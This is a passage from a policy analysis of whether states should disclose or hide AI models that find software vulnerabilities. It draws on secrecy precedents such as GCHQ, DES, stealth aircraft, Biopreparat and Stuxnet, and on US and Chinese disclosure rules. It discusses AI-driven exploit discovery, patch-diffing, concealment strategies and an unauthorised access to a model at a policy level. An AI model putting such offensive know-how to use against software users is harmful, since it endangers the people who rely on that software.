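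In this example, the state with the model loses ten of its 50 exploits by disclosing it, but it keeps finding new ones. It loses far more when rivals get an equally good model and use it on their own software first. Disclosure adds to that larger loss mainly if it speeds up the rivals' work on their model, which is the copying risk that Allison and Herzog raised about secret weapons in general.

The argument also relies on the assumption that undiscovered flaws won't run out. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses the theory of computing to argue that the supply of flaws is essentially unlimited. The empirical evidence is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. Their own records showed no sign of exhaustion by October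 2026.

Kim and colleagues found that whether new flaws become rarer as a search continues depends on the model. They gave each model the same budget and divided it into thirds. Grok 4.7 found 18 flaws in the first third, 6 in the second and 1 in the last. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, found 43 in the last third, nearly twice as many as in the second. A stronger model can still find many flaws in software where a weaker one has almost stopped finding them.

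However, a long list of flaws is less valuable than its length suggests, because many are too minor or too hard to reach to be useful. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that of 1,061 vulnerabilities researchers traced to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, only 14 had confirmed attacks. That count would not include successful espionage.

A rival can also respond by removing an entire class of flaws. In Google's Android system, for example, the share of vulnerabilities that came from certain memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as programmers moved to languages that prevent those errors. This took six years, so a state that provoked such a change would lose little in the short run.

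The owner of an existing stockpile of exploits faces a different problem, because other people's models may find the same exploits regardless of what the owner says. The forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* asks whether such owners will use their exploits before they stop working. It also gives a reason to wait, since an owner who expects to get a good model soon can replace any exploits it loses.

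By Green and Long's two conditions, a state should usually conceal a single exploit, because a rival that learns of it can patch the flaw. The state has much less reason to conceal that it has a good model, because the model can find new flaws to replace any the rival patches. It still has reason to hide which flaws the model has found, which software the model handles best and where the state has used it.

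### How defensive use leaks

A state with such a model will also want to protect itself, which is hard to do secretly. Governments mostly run the same commercial software as everyone else. If an American agency finds a flaw in Windows, it needs Microsoft to repair the code, and Microsoft will also send the repair to customers in Beijing, who can then work out what changed. Kim and colleagues compared Windows files before and after each security update, used AI to trace the changes, and identified 228 repaired flaws in nine months of updates.

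The state can protect itself more quietly by repairing its own copies of software for which it has the source code, or by switching off the vulnerable feature on its own machines. Both leave its companies, hospitals and allies exposed, and the administrators who make the change learn that something is wrong. Reporting flaws through a contractor hides the state's name but still gives up the exploits.

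Such a report is harder to notice than it was a few years ago. Only 43% of the vulnerability records from 2026 name a finder, and fewer than 3% name an AI system. A few hundred extra reports would hardly stand out among nearly 90,000.

More frequent rediscovery also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which AI makes searching almost free and adversaries find a flaw whether or not the state discloses it. Secrecy would then leave the state's own side exposed and gain it nothing. The models in the Windows experiment found few of the same flaws, which suggests that this point is still some way off. Until then, a state could reasonably report the flaws that several models find easily and keep secret those that only its best model finds after a long search.

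Anthropic's experience shows how quickly others can find and fix the flaws in a backlog. The security firm AISLE found and fixed one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it (Garrity, 2026, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Garrity later counted 18 findings that already had patches when Anthropic reported them (2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). A government keeping the same flaws secret would have lost them to those patches too.

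### Why a state might want others to know

An AI that finds software flaws makes deterrence easier than a single exploit does, because a rival cannot patch a model that it knows only by reputation, though it can build its own. The founder of the Chinese security firm 360 called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and argued that China needed a counterbalance, according to OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* (2026). Without one, he said, the Americans would enjoy "one-way transparency" into Chinese networks. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* predicted that fear of Mythos would push Chinese companies to catch up and give Beijing more reason to negotiate. A state that wants deterrence therefore has to accept that its rival will try to catch up faster.

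Prestige and sales are simpler motives for disclosure. 360 announced that its AI had found more than 3,400 vulnerabilities and that Chinese authorities had validated over 100 of them. OODA Loop interprets the announcement as a signal from Beijing. That is possible, but 360 sells security products, so it had a commercial reason to make the claim even without government encouragement.

Announcing a capability is not enough to reassure allies. The limited release of Mythos sidelined European governments, and according to Just Security, they questioned why a private American company was making decisions affecting their national security. An ally that knows about a capability but cannot use it may feel more dependent and less safe. Sharing access would help, but more people could then leak or misuse the model. At least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's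 vendors.

### Proving a capability without giving it away

For any of these purposes, the state needs proof that does not use up exploits it wants to keep. It can demonstrate the model on flaws that no longer matter much. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and succeeded in more than half of its attempts to build an exploit. The two exploits that Anthropic described in detail relied on flaws that had been patched more than a year earlier. Using old flaws was fairly safe, but a model's training data may have included descriptions of them, and the test measures skill at exploiting flaws that somebody else found.

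The Windows experiment suggests a better test. In an old version of a program, the flaws that its maker has since repaired serve as a partial answer key. An outside observer could choose the program, cut the model off from the internet and set a deadline. The state would hand over inputs that crash the program, and the observer would run them on fresh machines, as Kim and colleagues did with every report. They also compared each repair date with the end date of the model's training data, and found that at most 27 of 248 findings could have come from memory. The observer would learn how many flaws the model finds without seeing the model, and the state could withhold any flaw that nobody had yet repaired.

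The state could still cheat by having human experts secretly do some of the work. To prevent this, the deadline would have to be too short for people to meet, and the observer would have to control the conditions. Nobody outside the programme controlled them in the rigged American missile-defence test.

A state can also publish a cryptographic hash of a finding now and the finding itself later. Anthropic began doing this in April and has since turned the practice into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Each entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings after it has told the maintainer about the flaw, and names the software when the disclosure period ends. It marks withdrawn entries but keeps them on the list.

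The ledger should keep withdrawn entries, because otherwise a dishonest state could publish a thousand hashes, reveal the ten documents that turned out well and quietly drop the rest. Outsiders should therefore check how many entries the owner opens on time. In June, Garrity found ten that were still unopened after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. He later counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones. Outsiders should also check the dates, since Anthropic takes them from its own records and some are earlier than the day the hash appeared. A copy of the ledger saved by an outsider is better evidence of the date.

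A state could use this method without reporting anything to a software maker. It would publish its hashes, wait until someone else found and patched a flaw, and then release the document proving it had known about the flaw for months. It would give up only exploits that had already lost most of their value. When zero-days lasted seven years, this would have been too slow to be of much use. If serious flaws now last about five months, a state could prove a good part of its claim within a year.

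The documents would show only what the state could do when it wrote them, and they would not prove that an AI had found the flaws. The best sign of an AI's involvement would be many findings across many kinds of software within a few weeks. Every organisation that had used the software could also learn from each release what to look for in its old records. If the state had used the exploit, the release would help its victims discover the intrusion, so it could safely release only the documents on exploits it had never used.

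## How long have states kept comparable capabilities secret?

Past programmes suggest that a government can keep a capability secret for anything from a few years to several decades. The table compares five of them. A state can lose its monopoly on a capability long before anyone else learns that it had the capability, so the table shows both how long the monopoly lasted and how long the secret lasted where the two differ.

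| Programme | What the state hid, and from whom | What outsiders suspected | How it came out | How long it stayed secret | Did the state choose to reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography (GCHQ, Britain) | A way to send secret messages without first sharing a key; from all but a closed circle | Little, apart from unproven NSA claims of early knowledge | Academics found it in 1976–77; GCHQ published its papers in December 1997 | The idea for 6 years, GCHQ's work for almost 28 | Yes, two decades after the rediscovery |
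| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM and the NSA) | A general method of attacking ciphers; from other countries and academics | A deliberate weakness in an IBM cipher | Academics published the method in 1990; an IBM designer explained the history in 1994 | The method for about 16 years, IBM's knowledge of it for almost 20 | No; the designer spoke once the method was public |
| F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft (United States) | Their shape, performance and numbers; mainly from the Soviet Union | That they existed, and roughly how many | Official announcements in 1980 and 1988 | The F-117 for 10 years, 5 of them in service | Yes, in stages |
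| Biopreparat (Soviet Union) | Biological weapons research that broke a treaty; from foreign governments | Illegal work, after an anthrax outbreak in 1979 | A scientist defected in October 1989 | About 15 years | No |
| Stuxnet (probably the United States and Israel) | Sabotage of Iranian centrifuges; from the plant's operators | Little, because the software hid its effects | Security researchers found it in July 2010 | Under 5 years from development, under 3 from first known release | No |

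### When other researchers find the same thing

In the 1960s British cryptographers assumed that two people could exchange secret messages only if they already shared a secret key. Managing all those keys was difficult for the armed forces. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, found a way around the problem in a 1944 Bell Telephone report. The report proposed a telephone system in which the listener adds noise to the line and can then subtract it because he knows what he added. An eavesdropper hears speech obscured by the noise. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recounts how this led him to prove, in an internal report of January 1970, that the recipient of a message could similarly help to encrypt it.

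Clifford Cocks, a colleague, found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it, and recovering them from a large enough product is extremely difficult. In June 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, publicly raised the possibility of such a system. By April 1977 three researchers at MIT had a version of Cocks's method, now called RSA.

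So GCHQ had the idea to itself for a little over six years, and the practical method for less than three and a half. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while open researchers took only ten to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA. One likely reason is that Ellis, who admits that his number theory was weak, could put his question only to colleagues, whereas a published question reaches everyone who might answer it.

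Outsiders could not tell from any of this what GCHQ knew. Diffie and Hellman were unaware of the British work, which GCHQ did not officially disclose until 1997, according to *Whitfield Diffie* (US Department of Defense). *Going to war over prime numbers* (Times Higher Education) reported that Diffie later accepted the agency's claim to parallel invention. Ellis says that cryptographers normally reveal such secrets only when "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". In *Front doors and strong locks*, GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016), published Ellis's original 1970 papers after 46 years and conceded that the agency had not been "instinctively keen to share".

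Britain seems to have gained little from keeping public-key cryptography secret, although GCHQ had a six-year lead. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the first military device to use it dates from the 1980s, long after the academic work. Hannigan blames the delay on the high cost of computer processing at the time.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. The attacker has a machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, traces how the difference affects the encrypted versions, and works back to the key. An IBM team knew the method by 1974 and designed a cipher to resist it. That cipher became the American Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and the method stayed secret even though many people were studying DES, whose design contained clues to it.

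Coppersmith (1994), a member of IBM's design team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM published the whole cipher but, after discussions with the NSA, withheld the reasons for its design because they would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, and with it an American advantage over other countries. According to the journalist Steven Levy, as summarised in an encyclopedia entry hosted by SolarSPELL, IBM discovered the method itself and the NSA asked the company to keep it secret.

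Cryptographers looked for weaknesses in DES from 1977 onwards, but nobody published differential cryptanalysis until 1990. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two of the people who rediscovered it, then wrote a book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. They report in it that, shortly before the book went to the publisher, Coppersmith revealed that IBM had known the method since 1974.

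Some of the evidence was in a public document all that time. The lookup tables in DES resisted the attack far better than random tables would have, and outsiders had worked out several of the design rules from the published cipher. IBM was hiding this strength, but many people who noticed its silence about the design suspected a trap door. Outsiders can correctly suspect that a developer is holding something back and still guess wrongly what it is.

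Independent discovery ends any monopoly a state had on a capability, but outsiders can't infer from it that the state already had the capability. For example, the public learned of Ellis's earlier work only 21 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper.

### Large programmes and the traces they leave

Stealth aircraft could not have stayed as secret as Ellis's report, because they needed factories, an airfield and a large budget. Mahnken notes that the American press reported the first studies in June 1975, within a year of their start. Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced the technology in August 1980, partly to deflect criticism of the decision to cancel the B-1 bomber. The F-117 fighter would also soon need more money than the Pentagon could easily hide.

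The Pentagon still concealed the fighter itself, the F-117, which entered service in October 1983 at a new $200 million base in Nevada. The Pentagon unveiled the plane on 10 November 1988, just after a presidential election, and displayed the B-2 bomber twelve days later. Mahnken reports that secrecy added perhaps 10–15% to the cost of the B-2.

Outsiders got much right in the meantime. A New York Times article of May 1983, *Stealth Technology*, mentioned reports of a stealth fighter and plans for 110 stealth bombers. Another press article, *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, said 50 or more Lockheed fighters were missing from most public accounts. Lockheed eventually delivered 59. But a model kit of the fighter sold in 1986 looked little like the real aircraft. In March 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* relayed a report that the Pentagon and CIA had begun a deception programme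 covering 15 to 20 projects, including both stealth aircraft.

The Soviet Union learned much of this from the Western press. The CIA wrote in an August 1988 memo that the Soviets "likely have a good understanding of U.S. stealth programs", according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*. The Soviets also knew the theory behind stealth. American designers had drawn on a paper that the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev published in Moscow in 1966, according to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*. In its 1984 report *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction Applicable to a Future Stealth Program*, the CIA judged Soviet understanding of the theory comparable to that of the United States.

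Yet in 1985 American intelligence expected Soviet air defences to remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. Soviet sensors were limited, and the Soviet Union took about ten years to develop a new system. The United States kept most of its advantage even after losing much of its secret, because the Soviets could not quickly turn what they knew into equipment.

A smaller stealth programme stayed hidden for longer. TACIT BLUE, an experimental surveillance aircraft, flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985, but the government acknowledged it only in 1996. It was probably easier to hide because it never entered production or went to war.

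Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian Soviet organisation, kept its main secret for about 15 years despite its size. The Soviet Union decided to build a big biological weapons programme at about the time the United States gave up its own, in November 1969 (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). It at first opposed a British proposal for a treaty banning such weapons, but changed its position in 1971 and helped write the text (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The 1972 treaty provided for no inspections. From the mid-1970s the government ran much of the programme's research through Biopreparat, where several thousand scientists and technicians worked on potential weapons, according to Wright (2001) in *Vladimir Pasechnik*.

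In 1979 an anthrax epidemic struck a neighbourhood of Sverdlovsk downwind of a military biological facility. The epidemic raised Western suspicions, but Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, according to the National Security Archive, an American research institute. The West had no inside account of the Soviet biological weapons programme until late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Even then the Kremlin rebuffed British and American protests, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). The Spectator (1993) reported that by January 1993 the Russian president had admitted that weapons research caused the epidemic.

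Several thousand people kept Biopreparat's secret for about as long as ten or so designers and a few consultants kept IBM's, so the number of insiders alone is a poor guide to how long a secret will last. Soviet scientists could rarely travel or publish freely, and the staff of a "civilian" institute had an innocent explanation for most of what a visitor might see. Still, a large staff gives a foreign intelligence service more chances to learn the secret, and in Biopreparat's case one defector who knew enough was sufficient.

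### What happens once a state uses the capability

Stuxnet stayed secret for the shortest time of the five. It was malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. Its developers are "generally believed" to be the United States and Israel (UPI, 2013). The American security firm Symantec found that an early version was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. This version took over the plant's monitoring system. It could also have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013).

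An attack leaves a copy of the malware on other people's computers, but somebody still has to notice it. The later versions of Stuxnet spread more aggressively, and researchers found them in July 2010, about 13 months after the first of them appeared. The quieter early version went unrecognised for about five years. Symantec already had a copy in its malware database and recognised it only during a routine search for files that resembled known ones.

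An older sabotage tool, fast16, stayed secret much longer. Somebody used it in 2005 to tamper with the results of engineering and physics calculations, and the security firm SentinelOne identified it only in April 2026. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* says the firm found evidence of American authorship. Fountain (2026) reported in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* that the likely aim was to delay the programme. SentinelOne found the tool while looking for the earliest Windows malware to use a particular programming language. The name "fast16" had already appeared in a leak of NSA hacking tools, so part of the evidence had been public for some time.

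The Chinese security firm Antiy, in *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, argues that the timing of SentinelOne's report served American aims in the Middle East. Timing alone is weak evidence for this, since SentinelOne, a private firm, has its own reasons to publish a striking discovery. But a rival may interpret an exposure as a deliberate signal even if no government planned it.

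A state can lower the risk of exposure by leaving the capability unused. In 1986 the United States nearly sent the F-117 to attack Libya, but held it back because Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that it existed. Commanders therefore had to do without an expensive aircraft they wanted to use. The United States later used the F-117 in war, and in 1999 Serbian forces shot one down and reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia.

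### The secrets that nobody has found

All of these durations come from secrets that somebody eventually exposed. Nobody can list the programmes that are still hidden, and leaving them out makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

An illustrative calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose states began 100 secret programmes in 1975, and each had a 3% chance of becoming public every year until it did. On average, the programmes would stay secret for 33 years. But by 2026 a historian would know of only about 79 of them, which would have stayed secret for an average of about 20 years. The error is larger for recent programmes. If all 100 had begun in 2010, the historian would know of only 39, which would have stayed secret for an average of about eight years.

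The Soviet Ministry of Defence ran the larger and more important part of the country's biological weapons programme, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes as still unknown to outsiders, at least in the open literature. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that Russia may have kept some of that part going. The 15-year figure therefore applies only to the part that a defector knew about.

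The cases are also biased in the other direction, because historians tend to write about secrets that mattered and lasted, and few people would remember a programme that leaked in its second month. Five hand-picked cases can't show how long an average secret lasts, but they are more useful as evidence of how secrets end.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

The main difference today is that private companies are working publicly on the same problem. Ellis's colleagues had no outside competition largely because everyone thought the goal was impossible. Every AI developer learned from Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that their own goal was possible, and Anthropic expected others to catch up within a year. A state with a model one year ahead of the best public one would keep its monopoly for about a year if public progress continued, compared with six years for GCHQ.

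However, the state's own work could stay secret despite public progress, as happened for 21 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. Once an open-weight model reaches a given level, outsiders can safely assume that any competent intelligence service has reached at least that level, because it can download the model. The service could still conceal how much further it had gone.

IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis is the closest precedent for a government hiding an AI capability, since a company had the knowledge and withheld it after talking to the NSA. But IBM gave up little by staying quiet, because it was offering a cipher, not an attack. A company that sells AI models would lose revenue by hiding its best one, and a competitor might release an equal model a few months later. The company could more easily release the model and keep one technique secret, as IBM did with DES.

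A leading AI model also takes a great deal of equipment and engineering, which makes it more like a stealth aircraft than a mathematical idea. A published AI method does not give every state a model like Mythos, just as Ufimtsev's paper did not give the Soviet Union a stealth bomber. But Lockheed and Northrop built their aircraft for one customer, and no other firm was offering stealth bombers to the public. By contrast, several AI companies have both the equipment and a commercial reason to catch up.

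A civilian cover like Biopreparat's would be even easier to arrange for AI, because the same model can find software flaws to repair or to attack. But Biopreparat had no commercial competitors that might announce the same results, and the treaty gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to hide the work for as long as it could. No comparable treaty bans offensive AI capabilities.

The Soviet case also shows that a false suspicion can do harm. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", because it may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans never stopped, which encouraged the Soviet programme. A government that wrongly believes a rival is hiding a powerful AI might likewise speed up its own project.

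Use would probably expose an AI capability more slowly than it exposed Stuxnet. Investigators who recover an exploit can study how it works, but they can't necessarily tell who or what found the flaw. A state's victims could discover one exploit after another without learning that a single model had found all the flaws.

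## What would the United States and China disclose, judging by their rules and conduct?

Both countries have written rules for newly found software flaws, but those rules do not cover the AI models that find them. Officials and company executives would decide whether to announce or hide such a model, and they have no set procedure to follow. Their past conduct is therefore better evidence of what they would disclose than the rules alone.

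### The American rule for software flaws

An American agency that finds a software flaw that is not publicly known is supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An "equity" is an interest that some part of the government has in the outcome. A review board of officials from intelligence, law-enforcement and civilian departments decides whether to tell the software's maker about the flaw or keep it secret for a time, so that the government can use it for purposes such as espionage. National Security Council staff coordinate the process so that no single agency leads it, although the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the secretariat.

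According to Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017), Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said the board considers four groups of interests: defence; intelligence and law enforcement; commerce; and relations with international partners. Defence and commerce usually favour telling the maker, while intelligence work favours secrecy.

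Some flaws never reach the board. The National Cryptologic Foundation (2017) lists exceptions for flaws that foreign partners share with the United States and flaws used in sensitive operations. Flaws that outside researchers report to a security organisation for immediate response also skip the review, which makes sense because the researchers already want them fixed.

Another exception, which attracted more criticism, lets agreements with foreign or private partners limit the government's freedom to disclose a flaw, according to the charter as quoted in International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. A broker could therefore sell the government an exploit on condition that the government never tells the software's maker about the flaw. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Dark Reading that this was a problem because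 such agreements are reportedly very common in this area. A contract with an AI company could in principle contain a similar condition.

The U.S. government's record is mixed. The NSA used a Windows exploit called EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after somebody had stolen the exploit, which was later used in the WannaCry ransomware attack. In January 2020, the agency reported a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates and took public credit for it. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws through its review process in 2023. The government did not say how many it had kept, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it disclosed.

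AI strains a process built for such small numbers. Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects by November 2026. Spending an hour on each of 5,000 flaws would take the board about two and a half years of full-time work. An agency with a strong model would probably have to sort flaws by general rules and send the board only the hard cases.

Even when the VEP works as intended, the software maker learns about one flaw and nobody learns about the model that found it.

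### The encryption warning of December 2026

The closest thing to a test of American conduct came in the first week of December 2026 and concerned weaknesses in cryptography. These are harder to repair than ordinary software flaws because the fault lies in the mathematics, not in one company's code. The remedy is to move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods that can also withstand quantum computers. Organisations have to replace the old methods in every product that uses them, which can take years.

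On Wednesday 2 December the NSA advised the operators of national security systems to speed up this move immediately. It said "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms (Sabin 2026, *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*). The NSA and two other federal offices said in a joint statement the same day that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto 2026), a cryptographer called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

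The vagueness of the NSA's warning caused confusion. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the warning as a response to that research. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) was more cautious about the connection, because the NSA had referred to several companies and its guidance still recommended the standards that Anthropic had studied.

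The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and said that questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA".

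The companies identified themselves on Saturday 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as part of an attempt, coordinated with the Director of National Intelligence, to calm people after a week in which cryptocurrencies had plunged.

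Press reports based on unnamed sources gave more detail. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times then reported that the weakness affected elliptic-curve cryptography, a method that protects much web browsing, messaging and cryptocurrency. Its sources said that Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI had reproduced the result in November (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*).

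The table sorts these accounts by type of evidence and by the five levels of disclosure: existence, strength, method, flaws and the model itself.

| Source | Type of evidence | What it added | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and two other US offices, 2 December | Official statement | AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, with no immediate and widespread threat | Existence, and a little about strength |
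| NCSC, 3 December | Official statement | The discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published work | Existence |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Company claim | Each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models; post-quantum standards were unaffected | Existence, and a little about strength |
| VandeHei, 6 December | Unnamed sources | Breaking encryption was plausible with enough computing power; talks had gone on since summer | Strength |
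| New York Times, as retold by Tangermann | Unnamed sources | The weakness was in a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography | Flaws, in outline |

Official disclosure therefore stayed near the lowest level. Neither the government nor the companies published the method, and the models remained unreleased. Some people were told more than the public. In a post reproduced by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, wrote that he had been briefed and could not yet give all the details.

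### How much the NSA's guidance gave away

Outsiders quickly guessed which algorithm was affected. Along with its warning, the NSA had published guidance on which encryption methods operators should find and remove, and had suggested that larger versions of some established methods could serve as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded from this that the most common size of elliptic curve, 256 bits, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also reasoned that the attack would run on ordinary computers. A new quantum attack would be a significant threat only if somebody had also made great progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA had mentioned no such progress.

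Valsorda's inference was sensible but not certain. Matishak and Martin note that none of the methods on the NSA's removal list is approved for national security systems, so the agency might have been restating its existing policy. The New York Times report later supported him on the main point. If he and the Times are right, the identity of the affected method became public less than a week after the warning.

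The NSA could hardly have avoided this. Operators need to know what to replace first to protect themselves, and a foreign intelligence service can use the same instructions to see where to look. The instructions do not reveal the attack itself, and finding a weakness is much harder than knowing that one exists somewhere in elliptic-curve cryptography. But a rival with a strong model now has a good reason to search there.

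### What the case implies about American disclosure

The US government had strong defensive reasons to disclose. American banks, companies and agencies all use the affected kind of cryptography, and no single company could repair it quietly. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so each month of delay would expose more of them. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected because officials feared China might steal the companies' work.

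The NSA also gave up relatively little by issuing the warning. It had urged a move to post-quantum methods for years, and Otto notes that new purchases for national security systems had to use them from 1 January 2027 anyway. The agency did lose something, because foreign governments that follow its advice will be harder to spy on. The case is therefore some evidence that the US government will give up an intelligence opportunity when its own side is badly exposed.

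Private companies' disclosure of their discoveries is much weaker evidence that the US government would announce an offensive AI capability of its own. The companies' staff, partners and commercial interests made a long silence difficult. If the NSA had found such a weakness with its own model, fewer people would have known, and none of them would have had a product to protect. The government has never published an account of how the NSA uses Mythos.

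Two months or more may have passed between the discovery and the warning. During that time the United States had a hidden capability in the strict sense, even though private companies had made the discovery. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The NSA disputed part of this, telling the New York Times that it was not "slowing down advances in technology" and was working with the companies on defence. On either account, the best American models at a given moment may be untested by outsiders.

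Future discoveries may stay secret for longer. Tangermann, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, including security clearances for employees. Researchers with clearances would need permission to publish. In an earlier case, IBM's designers kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis after talking to the NSA. If the government adopts such rules, outsiders will be able to infer much less about what American companies' models can do from a lack of announcements.

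### China's 48-hour rule

The main Chinese rule came into force on 1 September 2021. It requires companies that make network products, which include most software and connected hardware, to report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has a fix, and they may not give details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation except that maker.

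The VEP governs what American agencies do with flaws they already hold, while the Chinese rule requires companies to report flaws to the state. China has not published an equivalent of the VEP charter showing how its agencies then decide whether to have a flaw fixed or use it.

The short deadline matters because almost nobody can repair a flaw in two days. Lbath and colleagues found that three months or more is typical. If a Chinese company took that long, the ministry would know about the flaw for nearly three months or more before customers could protect themselves.

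#### Do the security services use the reports?

The best evidence is about who receives the reports. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced them from the ministry's database to China's national computer emergency centre. That centre shares information with partners that include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The study shows that intelligence officers can get the reports, but it does not link any particular reported flaw to an attack.

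Microsoft came closer to alleging use in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, which said that Chinese state hackers had used more zero-days over the previous year and that this probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rule. The timing fits, but a growing and well-funded hacking programme could have produced the same increase.

An older case suggests that the ministry was already willing to use flaws in this way. In 2017, the security firm Recorded Future found that a national vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security published serious flaws unusually late, and it suspected that the ministry was first checking whether it could use them. When the firm looked again a few months later, the original publication dates of the late entries had been changed, which is hard to explain as ordinary bureaucratic delay.

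The government has also punished a company for telling others first. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, to the volunteers who maintain it. The industry ministry then suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly. This precedent gives a Chinese AI laboratory whose model finds thousands of flaws a reason to report them to the ministry promptly.

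China's 2021 rule would make a Chinese version of Project Glasswing difficult. A Chinese laboratory could tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but it could not legally share the unpatched flaw with a group of foreign companies that use Windows. It could give foreign companies the model and let them search for flaws themselves, because the rule covers information about flaws and not the tools that find them. Beijing might still object on other grounds.

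### What 360 has claimed

In June 2026 the security firm Qihoo 360 promoted a system named Tulongfeng as China's answer to Mythos, which the firm's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called a "cyber nuclear weapon". This was the most prominent Chinese claim to a comparable capability, and it came from a company rather than the state. Qihoo 360 said Chinese authorities had validated more than 100 of over 3,400 flaws, which gave the claim some official backing, but the authorities did not publish the flaws for others to check.

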